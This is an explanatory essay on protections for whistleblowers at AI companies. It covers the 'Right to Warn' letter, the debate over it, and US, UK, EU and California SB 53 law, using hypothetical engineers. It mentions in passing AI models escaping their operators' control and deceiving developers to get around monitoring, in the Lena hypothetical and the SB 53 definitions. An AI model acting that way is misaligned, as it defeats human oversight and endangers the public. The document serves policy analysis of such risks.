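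| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same bodies and the public |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes fail | All confidential information related to a concern | The public |

**No ban on criticism.** This principle commits a company not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Such hindering would include excluding critics from tender offers, which Saunders complained OpenAI had not yet ruled out.

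The wording leaves two gaps. It covers only risk-related criticism, so a company could still forbid other complaints about its management. Saunders' copy of the principle has no such limit. The wording also protects only vested benefits, so a company could fire a critic, and she would lose her unvested shares, without breaking this promise.

The letter calls for a verifiably anonymous process for current and former staff to report concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that staff can check for themselves that the company cannot identify them. Saunders wanted all the recipients to get the report at the same time, so that none of them could bury it. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep an embarrassing matter quiet.

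The letter includes an independent organisation because a regulator may not exist or may not understand the technology. The organisation would have to protect confidential details, but Saunders hoped it would have enough standing to announce that it had received several reports about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. This would warn the public without revealing secrets, provided the public trusted the organisation's judgement.

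**A culture of open criticism.** Mowshowitz thought the first three principles "should be entirely uncontroversial", but on Saunders's reading, this one is more demanding than it sounds. Staff could tell the public about confidential matters that bear on a risk, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. An employee whose managers don't care about fair decisions could say so openly.

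Saunders imagined a company that invites its staff each month to post about how their safety work is going, "warts and all". If the company quietly reprimands everyone who posts something negative, it has broken the principle. A company also breaks it by firing an employee for writing a paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. An employee who uses the monthly post to attack her manager over something unrelated is abusing the principle.

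Deciding what counts as a trade secret is difficult. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Publishing the result would warn the public, but rivals would also learn how capable the model is. The employee could therefore call the result a safety concern, while the company could call it a trade secret.

### When staff could go public

The fourth principle, which goes furthest, commits a company not to retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that once a company has an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". In either case, they should avoid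 releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

The condition gives companies a reason to build the process, because employees would be free to take their concerns to the public until one exists. Mowshowitz, who opposed this principle, agreed that OpenAI at least would probably not set up a proper procedure unless it faced consequences for not having one.

But the letter does not define failure or specify who decides that a process has failed. Saunders' example is an easy case because the process has clearly failed. Company policy promises a response within 30 days, and an employee who has heard nothing after 30 days speaks to a reporter, disclosing as little as possible.

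A harder hypothetical case involves Dana, an engineer whose company shortens its tests of whether a new model can help with biological weapons from six weeks to two. She reports this through the anonymous process. On day 25 the company replies that it has investigated, found two weeks sufficient and closed the matter. Dana then learns that the investigator interviewed only the manager who had shortened the tests. The company says the process worked because it received her report, looked into it and answered on time, while Dana says it failed because nobody examined the question she raised.

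If the process fails only when the company does not respond, Dana has no protection, and a company could defeat the principle by sending a polite refusal to everyone who reports a concern. If the process fails whenever the danger remains, Dana is protected, but so is every employee who loses an argument about safety and still believes she was right. Saunders leaned towards protecting Dana. He wrote that companies should avoid retaliating against someone who goes public "claiming the process has failed", so her claim alone would be enough.

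The independent organisation could settle many such cases. If Dana's report also went there, and either its experts agreed that two weeks was too short or the company refused to show them the test plan, she would have more than her own opinion to rely on. If the experts sided with the company, she would find it much harder to justify going to a newspaper. If her company had only an internal hotline, its process would not meet the letter's standard, so she would have been free to go public from the start.

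A better rule would probably ask whether Dana reasonably believed that the process had failed. Whistleblower laws commonly ask whether a worker had reasonable cause to believe what she reported, and the same test here would protect honest mistakes but not careless ones. The letter does not include this test. Someone would still have to judge what was reasonable, and Dana would gain little if the company were the judge.

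### The case against the fourth principle

Achiam told the signatories that they were making "a serious error". He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but said a narrower request, to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material, would have been enough. He called it "obviously crazy" to have a policy that in effect gave safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. Such disclosures could be dangerous even when well meant. For example, an employee who revealed how her company had trained a hazardous model might help someone else build one.

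Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. Safety staff can influence a product only if the people building it tell them what is happening. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting a colleague to sensitive meetings if she had announced that she might try to stop their launch or talk about it afterwards. If that happened, the people most worried about a launch would hear about its problems last, and the company would become less safe.

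Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She wrote that colleagues had sought her out to discuss the ethics of launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is decent evidence that a person can object without being shut out. It doesn't fully answer Achiam, because objecting in a meeting is different from describing the meeting to a reporter.

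AIWI lists the signatories Saunders and Ziegler as employees of Anthropic and Nanda as the head of a research team at Google DeepMind, so asking for this right in public did not make them unemployable. However, none of the three is known to have used it, and a company might treat someone who had leaked information very differently.

The chance of a mistaken disclosure also grows with the number of people who could make one. Suppose 200 employees know about a worrying but harmless test result, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear about it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them goes public is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In practice colleagues talk to one another, which should lower the figure, as should a requirement to report internally first. Still, if any employee may disclose, the decision will tend to rest with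 whoever is most alarmed.

Most whistleblowers seem to be more cautious than this. A journalist who had worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer that they usually treat the media as a last resort, after raising a concern informally and then trying and failing to use an official channel. If so, the fourth principle mostly describes what they already do. But these whistleblowers faced severe penalties for leaking, and the principle would remove some of those penalties, so it might also encourage less careful people to go public.

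Staff who report internally first also risk retaliation. AIWI cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This share may be high because most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, so it does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to the press. Mowshowitz pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who said OpenAI had fired him partly for sharing a security memo with its board.

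Mowshowitz rejected Achiam's "carte blanche" description, but thought that the fourth principle would do more harm than good if companies implemented it fully, and that any promise not to retaliate would lack credibility. He preferred that companies adopt only the first three principles. An employee who judges the danger bad enough, he thought, should break the rules and accept the consequences.

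He could accept that a company might dismiss someone who disclosed its secrets, but he thought it highly reasonable to ask, at a minimum, that it not sue her for damages or blacklist her. This compromise would keep some deterrent against careless leaks while sparing a sincere whistleblower from financial ruin, though she would still lose her job and any unvested shares.

### How the companies responded

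OpenAI spokespeople replied the same day that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee of directors and company safety leaders. Altman sat on the committee. The hotline had opened in April, so it was not a concession to the letter. In its statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles.

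Google declined to comment to the New York Times. Neither Google nor Anthropic immediately responded to the Washington Post, whose report Stars and Stripes carried. Ziegler made much the same point as Hilton, telling CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its commitments to safety testing.

Platformer predicted that people who already feared AI would be glad that some insiders shared their concern, while people who did not would see another warning without evidence. It criticised the signatories for failing to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, but agreed that people inside AI companies should be able to discuss the risks they see.

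### Whether any company has adopted the principles

No frontier AI company is known to have formally adopted all four principles. Several have taken steps towards the first two. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed non-disparagement terms from their standard exit papers in 2024. AIWI reports that in the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index, only Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero means the company has published no such protection, which does not prove that it gags its staff.

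OpenAI's internal reporting policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), was published in October 2024. It described AI safety concerns as violations of law, regulation or company policy, which left out the lawful dangers that had prompted the letter. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also covers anything that "could create a serious health or safety risk". Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI (2025) explained that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models.

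Neither policy provides the process the signatories described. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and the company says only that certain issues "may" also reach a committee of its board. Employees can still contact government agencies themselves. The Information also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

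OpenAI's position on public disclosure is close to Achiam's. When it released the revised policy in January 2026, the company said that, like others in its industry, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets (OpenAI, 2026). Citing national security, it said its confidentiality agreements still prohibited current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who gave a newspaper a trade secret because every other channel had failed her would therefore break her contract, even if the danger was real.

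## Whistleblower law and dangers that break no law

OpenAI's exception for legally protected disclosures helps its staff only when the law protects what they disclose. In most cases, American law protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking, a limit called the illegality requirement.

Lena, a hypothetical engineer, works at a privately owned AI lab in San Francisco. Before anyone uses a new model, the lab normally tests whether the model would try to escape its operators' control. Lena learns that her colleagues skipped this test on the latest model, which the company's staff now use to write code. No law required the test, and the few statutes written for AI companies do not apply to her lab. She considers telling the board, a regulator, a third-party evaluator or a newspaper.

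### What makes a disclosure protected

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns, who receives it and whether the reporter is sure enough that it is true.

Whistleblower laws nearly always cover employees. Some leave out contractors, which LawAI considers a mistake for AI because outside testers are well placed to notice new risks. Most laws require only that whistleblowers reasonably believe what they report. Lena's difficulties are mainly with what she would report and whom she might tell.

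| Law | What the report must concern | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies; people in the company with authority over her or power to fix the problem |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules, at listed companies | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors and company investigators |
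| Dodd-Frank Act | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | A suspected breach of any law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health, safety or the environment, among others | The employer, a lawyer and designated regulators; anyone else on stricter conditions |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law in listed areas | The employer and public authorities; the public on stricter conditions |

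Even a protected worker can lose her job. The law lets her sue or complain to an agency afterwards, usually for money or reinstatement. Lena therefore has to decide whether to speak without a court ruling on whether she qualifies for protection.

Congress has written whistleblower rules one industry at a time. Sonia Katyal's law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (written in 2018, posted online in 2026) counts protections in more than fifty federal statutes besides the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Some of these statutes protect workers who report dangers that break no law. A railway worker, for example, is protected when reporting "hazardous safety or security conditions", whether or not the conditions violate a rule (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). No general federal statute gives Lena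 the same right.

### Telling the board or a regulator in California

Lena's best hope is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. The employment-law site Work Lawyers describes it as unusually broad, covering reports by almost any worker in the state about virtually any law. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), an employee can report to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A regulator certainly qualifies and the board probably does, but an outside evaluator or a newspaper does not.

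But wherever Lena takes her report, it has to concern something she has "reasonable cause to believe" violated a statute, rule or regulation. Oddly, a colleague who reasonably but mistakenly thought that a regulation required the test would be protected if he reported the omission to the board. Lena would not be, because she has checked the law and knows that nothing required the test.

A California whistleblower notice published by CSUDH, a state university, also lists unsafe working conditions as something employees may report. Lena could argue that a model that escapes control would endanger her co-workers. This argument is weak, because the provision concerns employees' own health and safety, and most of the harm she fears would fall on people outside the company.

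Forty-four states limit at-will employment with a judge-made "public policy exception", which can protect a worker whose dismissal harms the public interest. But *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* found that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. If the lab fires Lena for telling the board about a danger that breaks no law, she probably has no claim.

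She would have a better chance in Illinois, which protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar rule. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that AI dangers may not meet the same standard in federal law, because experts disagree about the risks and nobody can say in advance what form they will take or when they will arise.

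The word "specific" is a further problem for Lena. By skipping the test, the lab also avoided producing the evidence that would make the danger specific. She can name the model and the missing test, but she can't say whether the model is dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes one proposal that would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. That would cover Lena, though it might also cover almost anyone sincerely worried about advanced AI.

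The best case for keeping the illegality requirement has three parts. A court can more easily decide whether a worker had reason to suspect a breach of the law than whether a model might escape. The requirement also discourages staff from treating every lost argument over testing as whistleblowing. Finally, a regulator that learns of lawful conduct may be unable to do anything about it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting reports of public danger, but gives equal importance to having an agency with the power to act on them.

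These are good reasons to be careful about which dangers count and who may hear about them, but weaker reasons for letting a company fire Lena for telling its own board. The board can order the test the same afternoon, no secret leaves the company, and a mistaken warning takes up only an hour of the directors' time.

### What changes if the lab lists its shares

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, bank fraud, mail or wire fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. Lena's lab is privately owned, so the act ordinarily doesn't protect her.

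If the lab lists its shares, she gains a federal right to take such reports to her superiors or to the government. The act makes any waiver of this right unenforceable, including an agreement that would force her into private arbitration. Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* explains that the act requires whistleblowers to use an administrative process before going to court. In practice, this means filing a complaint with the Department of Labor.

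If OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, many more AI staff will have this protection. But going public would not make the skipped test illegal. To be protected, Lena would have to reasonably believe that the lab had also deceived its shareholders or broken a rule about what it must tell them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also help staff of private companies. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* says the SEC's whistleblower programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice a company gives the SEC when it raises money without a public offering. This reading is sound, though the firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in interpreting the law broadly.

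Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. Digital Realty, a property trust, fired Paul Somers after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, about possible securities violations. An appeals court ruled for him, partly because it thought a literal reading of the act's definition of a whistleblower would narrow the protection "to the point of absurdity". In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously adopted the literal reading in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision* (2018), the Court held that a whistleblower is someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of securities law.

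The order of events can therefore decide Lena's case, even if she has good evidence of fraud. If she tells the board on Monday and the lab fires her on Tuesday, Dodd-Frank does not protect her, even if she writes to the SEC on Wednesday. If she had written to the SEC on Sunday, the act would cover her. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects internal reports. At a private lab, then, federal securities law discourages staff from raising the problem internally first, as most employers want them to.

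### Trade secrets, evaluators and newspapers

A law against retaliation does not necessarily stop an employer from suing a whistleblower for disclosing information. Tofigh Law says that section 1102.5 does not cover the disclosure of trade secrets. Federal law fills part of this gap. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

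A worker who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected breach of law can also give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if she files the documents under seal. The employer must mention the immunity in any contract that governs trade secrets, according to the text on govinfo.

Lena faces the illegality requirement again here. She can probably show documents to a lawyer to find out whether the lab broke a law, because that looks like investigating a suspected violation. If the lawyer says it did not, the immunity does not cover a letter to a regulator about the danger alone. The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, so it does not prevent the lab from firing her.

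The fact that a lab skipped a test may not be a trade secret, since it would be of little use to a competitor, but an employee's confidentiality agreement almost certainly covers it. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even when the employer would lose.

A third-party evaluator would understand Lena's report better than most regulators would, but none of these American laws lists evaluators among those who may receive it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers because they fear breaching their contracts, and suggests that companies spell out what staff may share. If Lena's lab has hired an evaluator and told staff to answer its questions, she can mention the skipped test without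 breaching anything. Otherwise, a private message to the evaluator carries much the same legal risk as a call to a newspaper, though it is far less likely to expose a secret to competitors.

### If the lab had promised the test

Some lawyers think AI staff already have more protection than the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter suggested. Ronickher and LaGarde took that position in *Despite Regulation Lag, AI Whistleblowers Have Protections* (2023), nine months before the letter. The most promising argument for existing protection depends on what a company has told people about its safety work.

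Lena's case would be different if the lab's website and its presentation to investors both said that every model passes a loss-of-control test before anyone uses it. Skipping the test would still break no safety law, but the statement would be false. Deceiving investors about something that matters to them is securities fraud, and deceiving customers can break federal and state consumer law. Because section 1102.5 covers reports about any law, Lena could tell the board or a regulator that the lab may be misleading the public, and she would have a good argument that the statute protects her.

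Lawyers for the anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers used the investor version of this argument in 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments, in addition to their complaint under Rule 21F-17 about its contracts. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* observes that the same reasoning would leave staff with nothing to report if a company built dangerous models without making any safety commitments.

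It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lab that says only that it "takes safety seriously" makes almost no statements that its staff could later report as false, unlike a lab that publishes a detailed testing policy. The large AI companies have already weakened some of their public commitments, whatever their reasons, and each commitment they drop leaves their staff with fewer false statements to report.

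A company's safety policy alone is a weak substitute for a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts the governor had convened, recognised that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. LawAI asked the group to make clear that it was not proposing to protect only whistleblowers who report a breach of company policy. Under such a rule, staff at the companies with the weakest policies would have the least protection.

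Bullock and Arnold doubt that the argument works reliably even when a company has misled the public. In their hypothetical, a safety evaluation shows that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, but the company releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results. They write that if a disaster followed, an enterprising prosecutor might bring successful charges under one of America's very broad criminal laws. Until then, it would be highly uncertain whether the company had broken the law, and doubtful whether an employee fired after reporting it in confidence would have any legal recourse.

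They may be too pessimistic about California, where Lena would need only reasonable cause to believe that the false statements were illegal. Their point about timing is harder to answer, because she can't wait six years to learn whether she was legally a whistleblower. They cite Napster, which began letting people share music files in 1999, when nobody was sure whether that was legal. The courts were still settling the status of its successors in 2005.

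The effect of these laws also depends on enforcement. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, reports that the SEC set up a unit in February 2025 whose targets include AI fraud, and made companies' claims about AI a priority for its 2026 inspections. But under its current chair, the SEC had charged only one AI-related fraud by March 2026. Its awards to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and it had become less active in acting against contracts that impede reporting.

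Debevoise nevertheless told its clients to take the risk seriously. Dismissed staff can sue under state law without help from a federal agency, and the deadline for bringing fraud cases falls after the present administration ends. Existing law therefore covers much of what staff might want to report at companies that make detailed claims about safety. It covers least at companies that have said little, and at any company a frightened employee must find the right legal theory before she speaks. One AI worker quoted in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

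### The same engineer in London

In Britain, Lena does not need to find a breach of law. The whistleblower rules that the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* cover information that tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show this and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

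The word "likely" could still be a problem for Lena's claim. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal considering another part of the same provision took it to mean more probable than not. If Lena thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model will escape, she doesn't think that harm is likely. Her better argument is that the lab is endangering people now. A haulier that sends out a lorry without checking its brakes endangers other drivers even if the lorry will probably arrive safely. A tribunal might accept the comparison, but British courts have little experience of applying these rules to AI.

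If she gets past that point, she can tell her employer without meeting any further condition, and that should cover telling the board. She can also go to a regulator the government has designated for the purpose, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, is one such body, as its *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* confirms. Its remit includes dangers that work creates for the public, although a misbehaving AI model is very different from its usual cases.

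The evaluator and the newspaper are possible too, on stricter terms. Lena must not act for personal gain, and going to that person must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions:

- She has already told her employer or a designated regulator substantially the same thing.
- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them.
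- No designated regulator covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

She doesn't have to meet these conditions if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". A real risk of losing control of an advanced model might well qualify. In every case the tribunal considers whom she told. Telling an evaluator who can assess the danger and keep the details private is much easier to justify than telling a newspaper.

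British law also voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so Lena's confidentiality agreement cannot block a report that meets these conditions. She can claim unfair dismissal without completing the usual qualifying period. MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?* warns that a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to 25 per cent if she acted in bad faith, for example because of a grudge, and that the law does not protect her for merely threatening to disclose.

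### The same engineer in Paris

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for national laws. It protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as public procurement, financial services, product safety and consumer protection. If skipping the test broke none of these rules, the directive does not cover Lena's report, however dangerous the model is. Kiefer (2025), in *Filling the A.I. Gap*, argues that European and American law share the same fault, since both leave out practices that are unsafe but not explicitly illegal. For companies covered by the EU's AI Act, a violation of that act can count as the breach the directive requires.

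But member states may go beyond the minimum, as National Whistleblower Center's *What is the European Whistleblower Directive?* explains, and France has done so. Its whistleblower law, passed in 2016 and revised in 2022, also covers a threat or harm to the general interest. Lena's report would have a fair chance of protection in Paris, mainly because of this broader law.

The directive is more useful on when a worker may go public, which the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter left vague. Article 15 protects a worker who goes public after reporting to a public authority, with or without telling her employer first, and seeing no appropriate action within the deadline. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. Reporting only to the company is not enough. It is harder for an employer to close the matter with a polite refusal when the worker can take the complaint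 to an authority the employer does not control.

Article 15 also has an emergency exception, which lets a worker go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance because the damage could be irreversible. The letter has no such exception once a company has set up an adequate process, so on this point its signatories asked for less than European law already gives. The directive also lets a worker go public without first reporting to the authority if she reasonably fears retaliation for reporting to it or sees little prospect that it will deal with the breach.

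In other respects the letter is broader than the directive. It covers any risk-related concern, lawful or not, and lets staff go public whenever a company lacks a proper anonymous process. It also lets staff report to an independent expert organisation. The directive provides for reports to the employer, to authorities and to the public, but not for a private conversation with an evaluator.

If the lab then dismisses Lena, Article 21 makes her case easier to prove. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and was harmed afterwards, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had a legitimate reason. The European Union's list of forbidden retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services and sending the worker for a psychiatric assessment. California has a similar presumption, but only when the employer acts within 90 days of the report. Korbak says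 OpenAI waited four months and gave him its reasons only verbally. A worker treated that way would have much more to prove in California than in France.

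## Laws written to protect AI workers

Lena, the hypothetical engineer whose lab skipped a safety test, had little protection in California because no law required the test. Lawmakers can help someone in her position by protecting reports of serious danger even when no one has broken a law, or by placing legal duties on AI companies, so that an employee has a breach to report when her company neglects one. California has done both since January 2026, though its protection for reporting dangers that break no law covers only a small group of workers. The European Union has relied mainly on duties, and a bill in the US Senate would protect reports of danger nationwide.

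### Who California's SB 53 covers

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and then convened a group of experts to advise on how to regulate the largest models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). This second attempt led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). SB 53's rules on staff took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*).

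The act applies to "frontier developers", which the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The best-known AI companies almost certainly meet both tests, but the act does not cover a small lab that builds something dangerous with less computing power.

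The act's main protections go only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The definition clearly covers someone who runs safety tests, but probably not a product engineer who finds a safety problem by chance. It does not mention contractors or former staff.

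Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility for protection. The Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, about a week before it voted. Limiting protection to safety staff is defensible, because they are the most likely to understand what they have found, and a smaller group has fewer chances to disclose something by mistake. But employers decide who does safety work. If a company moves a critic from its testing team to a product team, she may lose protection for anything she reports afterwards.

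### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This ground has no illegality requirement, but the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

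- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The act covers reports of dangers that have not yet caused harm. An employee can report a model that might kill 60 people, but a model that would probably kill 40 does not qualify. A chatbot that worsens the mental health of thousands of users one at a time does not qualify either, because no single incident harms enough people. The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would give little help to staff who object to lawful military use.

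*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case that illustrates a gap in California's law. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, the law might not protect her, because child-safety concerns would not normally meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

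SB 53 protects covered employees who report either a catastrophic risk or their company's violation of the act itself. Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, which overlooks the second ground. That ground may turn out to be more useful, because the act imposes many requirements on companies. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

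Because a company must comply with its framework, breaking a voluntary safety promise in it is now a violation in its own right, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Before 2026, an employee who saw her company break its own safety policy had to argue that the company had deceived investors or customers.

### Lena at a large frontier developer

Suppose Lena's lab has grown into a large frontier developer, and she tells her manager or the state attorney general about the skipped test. Her protection depends on her job and on what the lab's framework promised.

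| Lena's job | The framework promised the test | The framework did not promise it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | SB 53 and California's general whistleblower statute both protect her | SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| Product engineer | The general statute protects her | Probably no protection |
| Outside contractor | SB 53's staff protections do not cover her | SB 53's staff protections do not cover her |

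The product engineer benefits from SB 53 despite not being a covered employee. California's general statute, section 1102.5, protects employees who report a breach of any law, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of non-covered employees to use that section when they report breaches of the act.

A safety tester whose lab promised nothing is in a weaker position. She does not have to persuade a court that loss of control counts, because it is one of the listed risks, but she still has to show that the danger is specific, which is hard without the test results.

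Labs have some control over which column applies. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, including from models used only by its own staff, but the act does not list the tests the company must run. A lab can also remove a promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the lab removed a promise ten days ago and has not yet published the change, Lena could reasonably believe that the promise still stands, and her report should still qualify.

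Her protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The board probably counts as having authority over her. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because that state agency receives the companies' incident reports and also accepts reports from the public. If Lena wrote to that office about a danger that broke no law, the act would not clearly protect her. The list also omits third-party evaluators and newspapers.

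### The anonymous process and the remedies

A large frontier developer must offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

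These rules give Lena some of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. A company that receives her report in March can't ignore it until the summer, and its directors can't later claim they weren't told. However, the company runs the process itself. It doesn't have to let her check that the process is anonymous, and it doesn't have to send her report to a regulator or an independent organisation.

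The wording also leaves a small gap in protection. Lena may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who is sincere but careless could use the channel as intended and still lack protection if the company identified her.

If the company punishes Lena for her report, she can sue. She first has to show that the report was a "contributing factor", which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Suppose her manager complains in an email about the report and fires her a month later for missing deadlines. The email would be strong evidence that the report contributed to her firing, and the company would then need strong evidence that it fires people for missing deadlines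 like hers. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

An employee who sues can also ask the court to stop the retaliation before trial. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A company might reasonably object to letting someone keep access to its systems while it suspects her of mishandling secrets. The act partly addresses this by letting the company discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim, but that conduct will be hard to separate from the claim when the dispute is about what she disclosed.

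A frontier developer also may not enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or a yearly written notice that they acknowledge.

### Whether anyone has used the new protections

No lawsuit under SB 53's employee provisions is publicly known. This is little indication of how many employees have made reports, because the act exempts those reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports each year, which should give outsiders their first evidence of whether employees are using the provisions.

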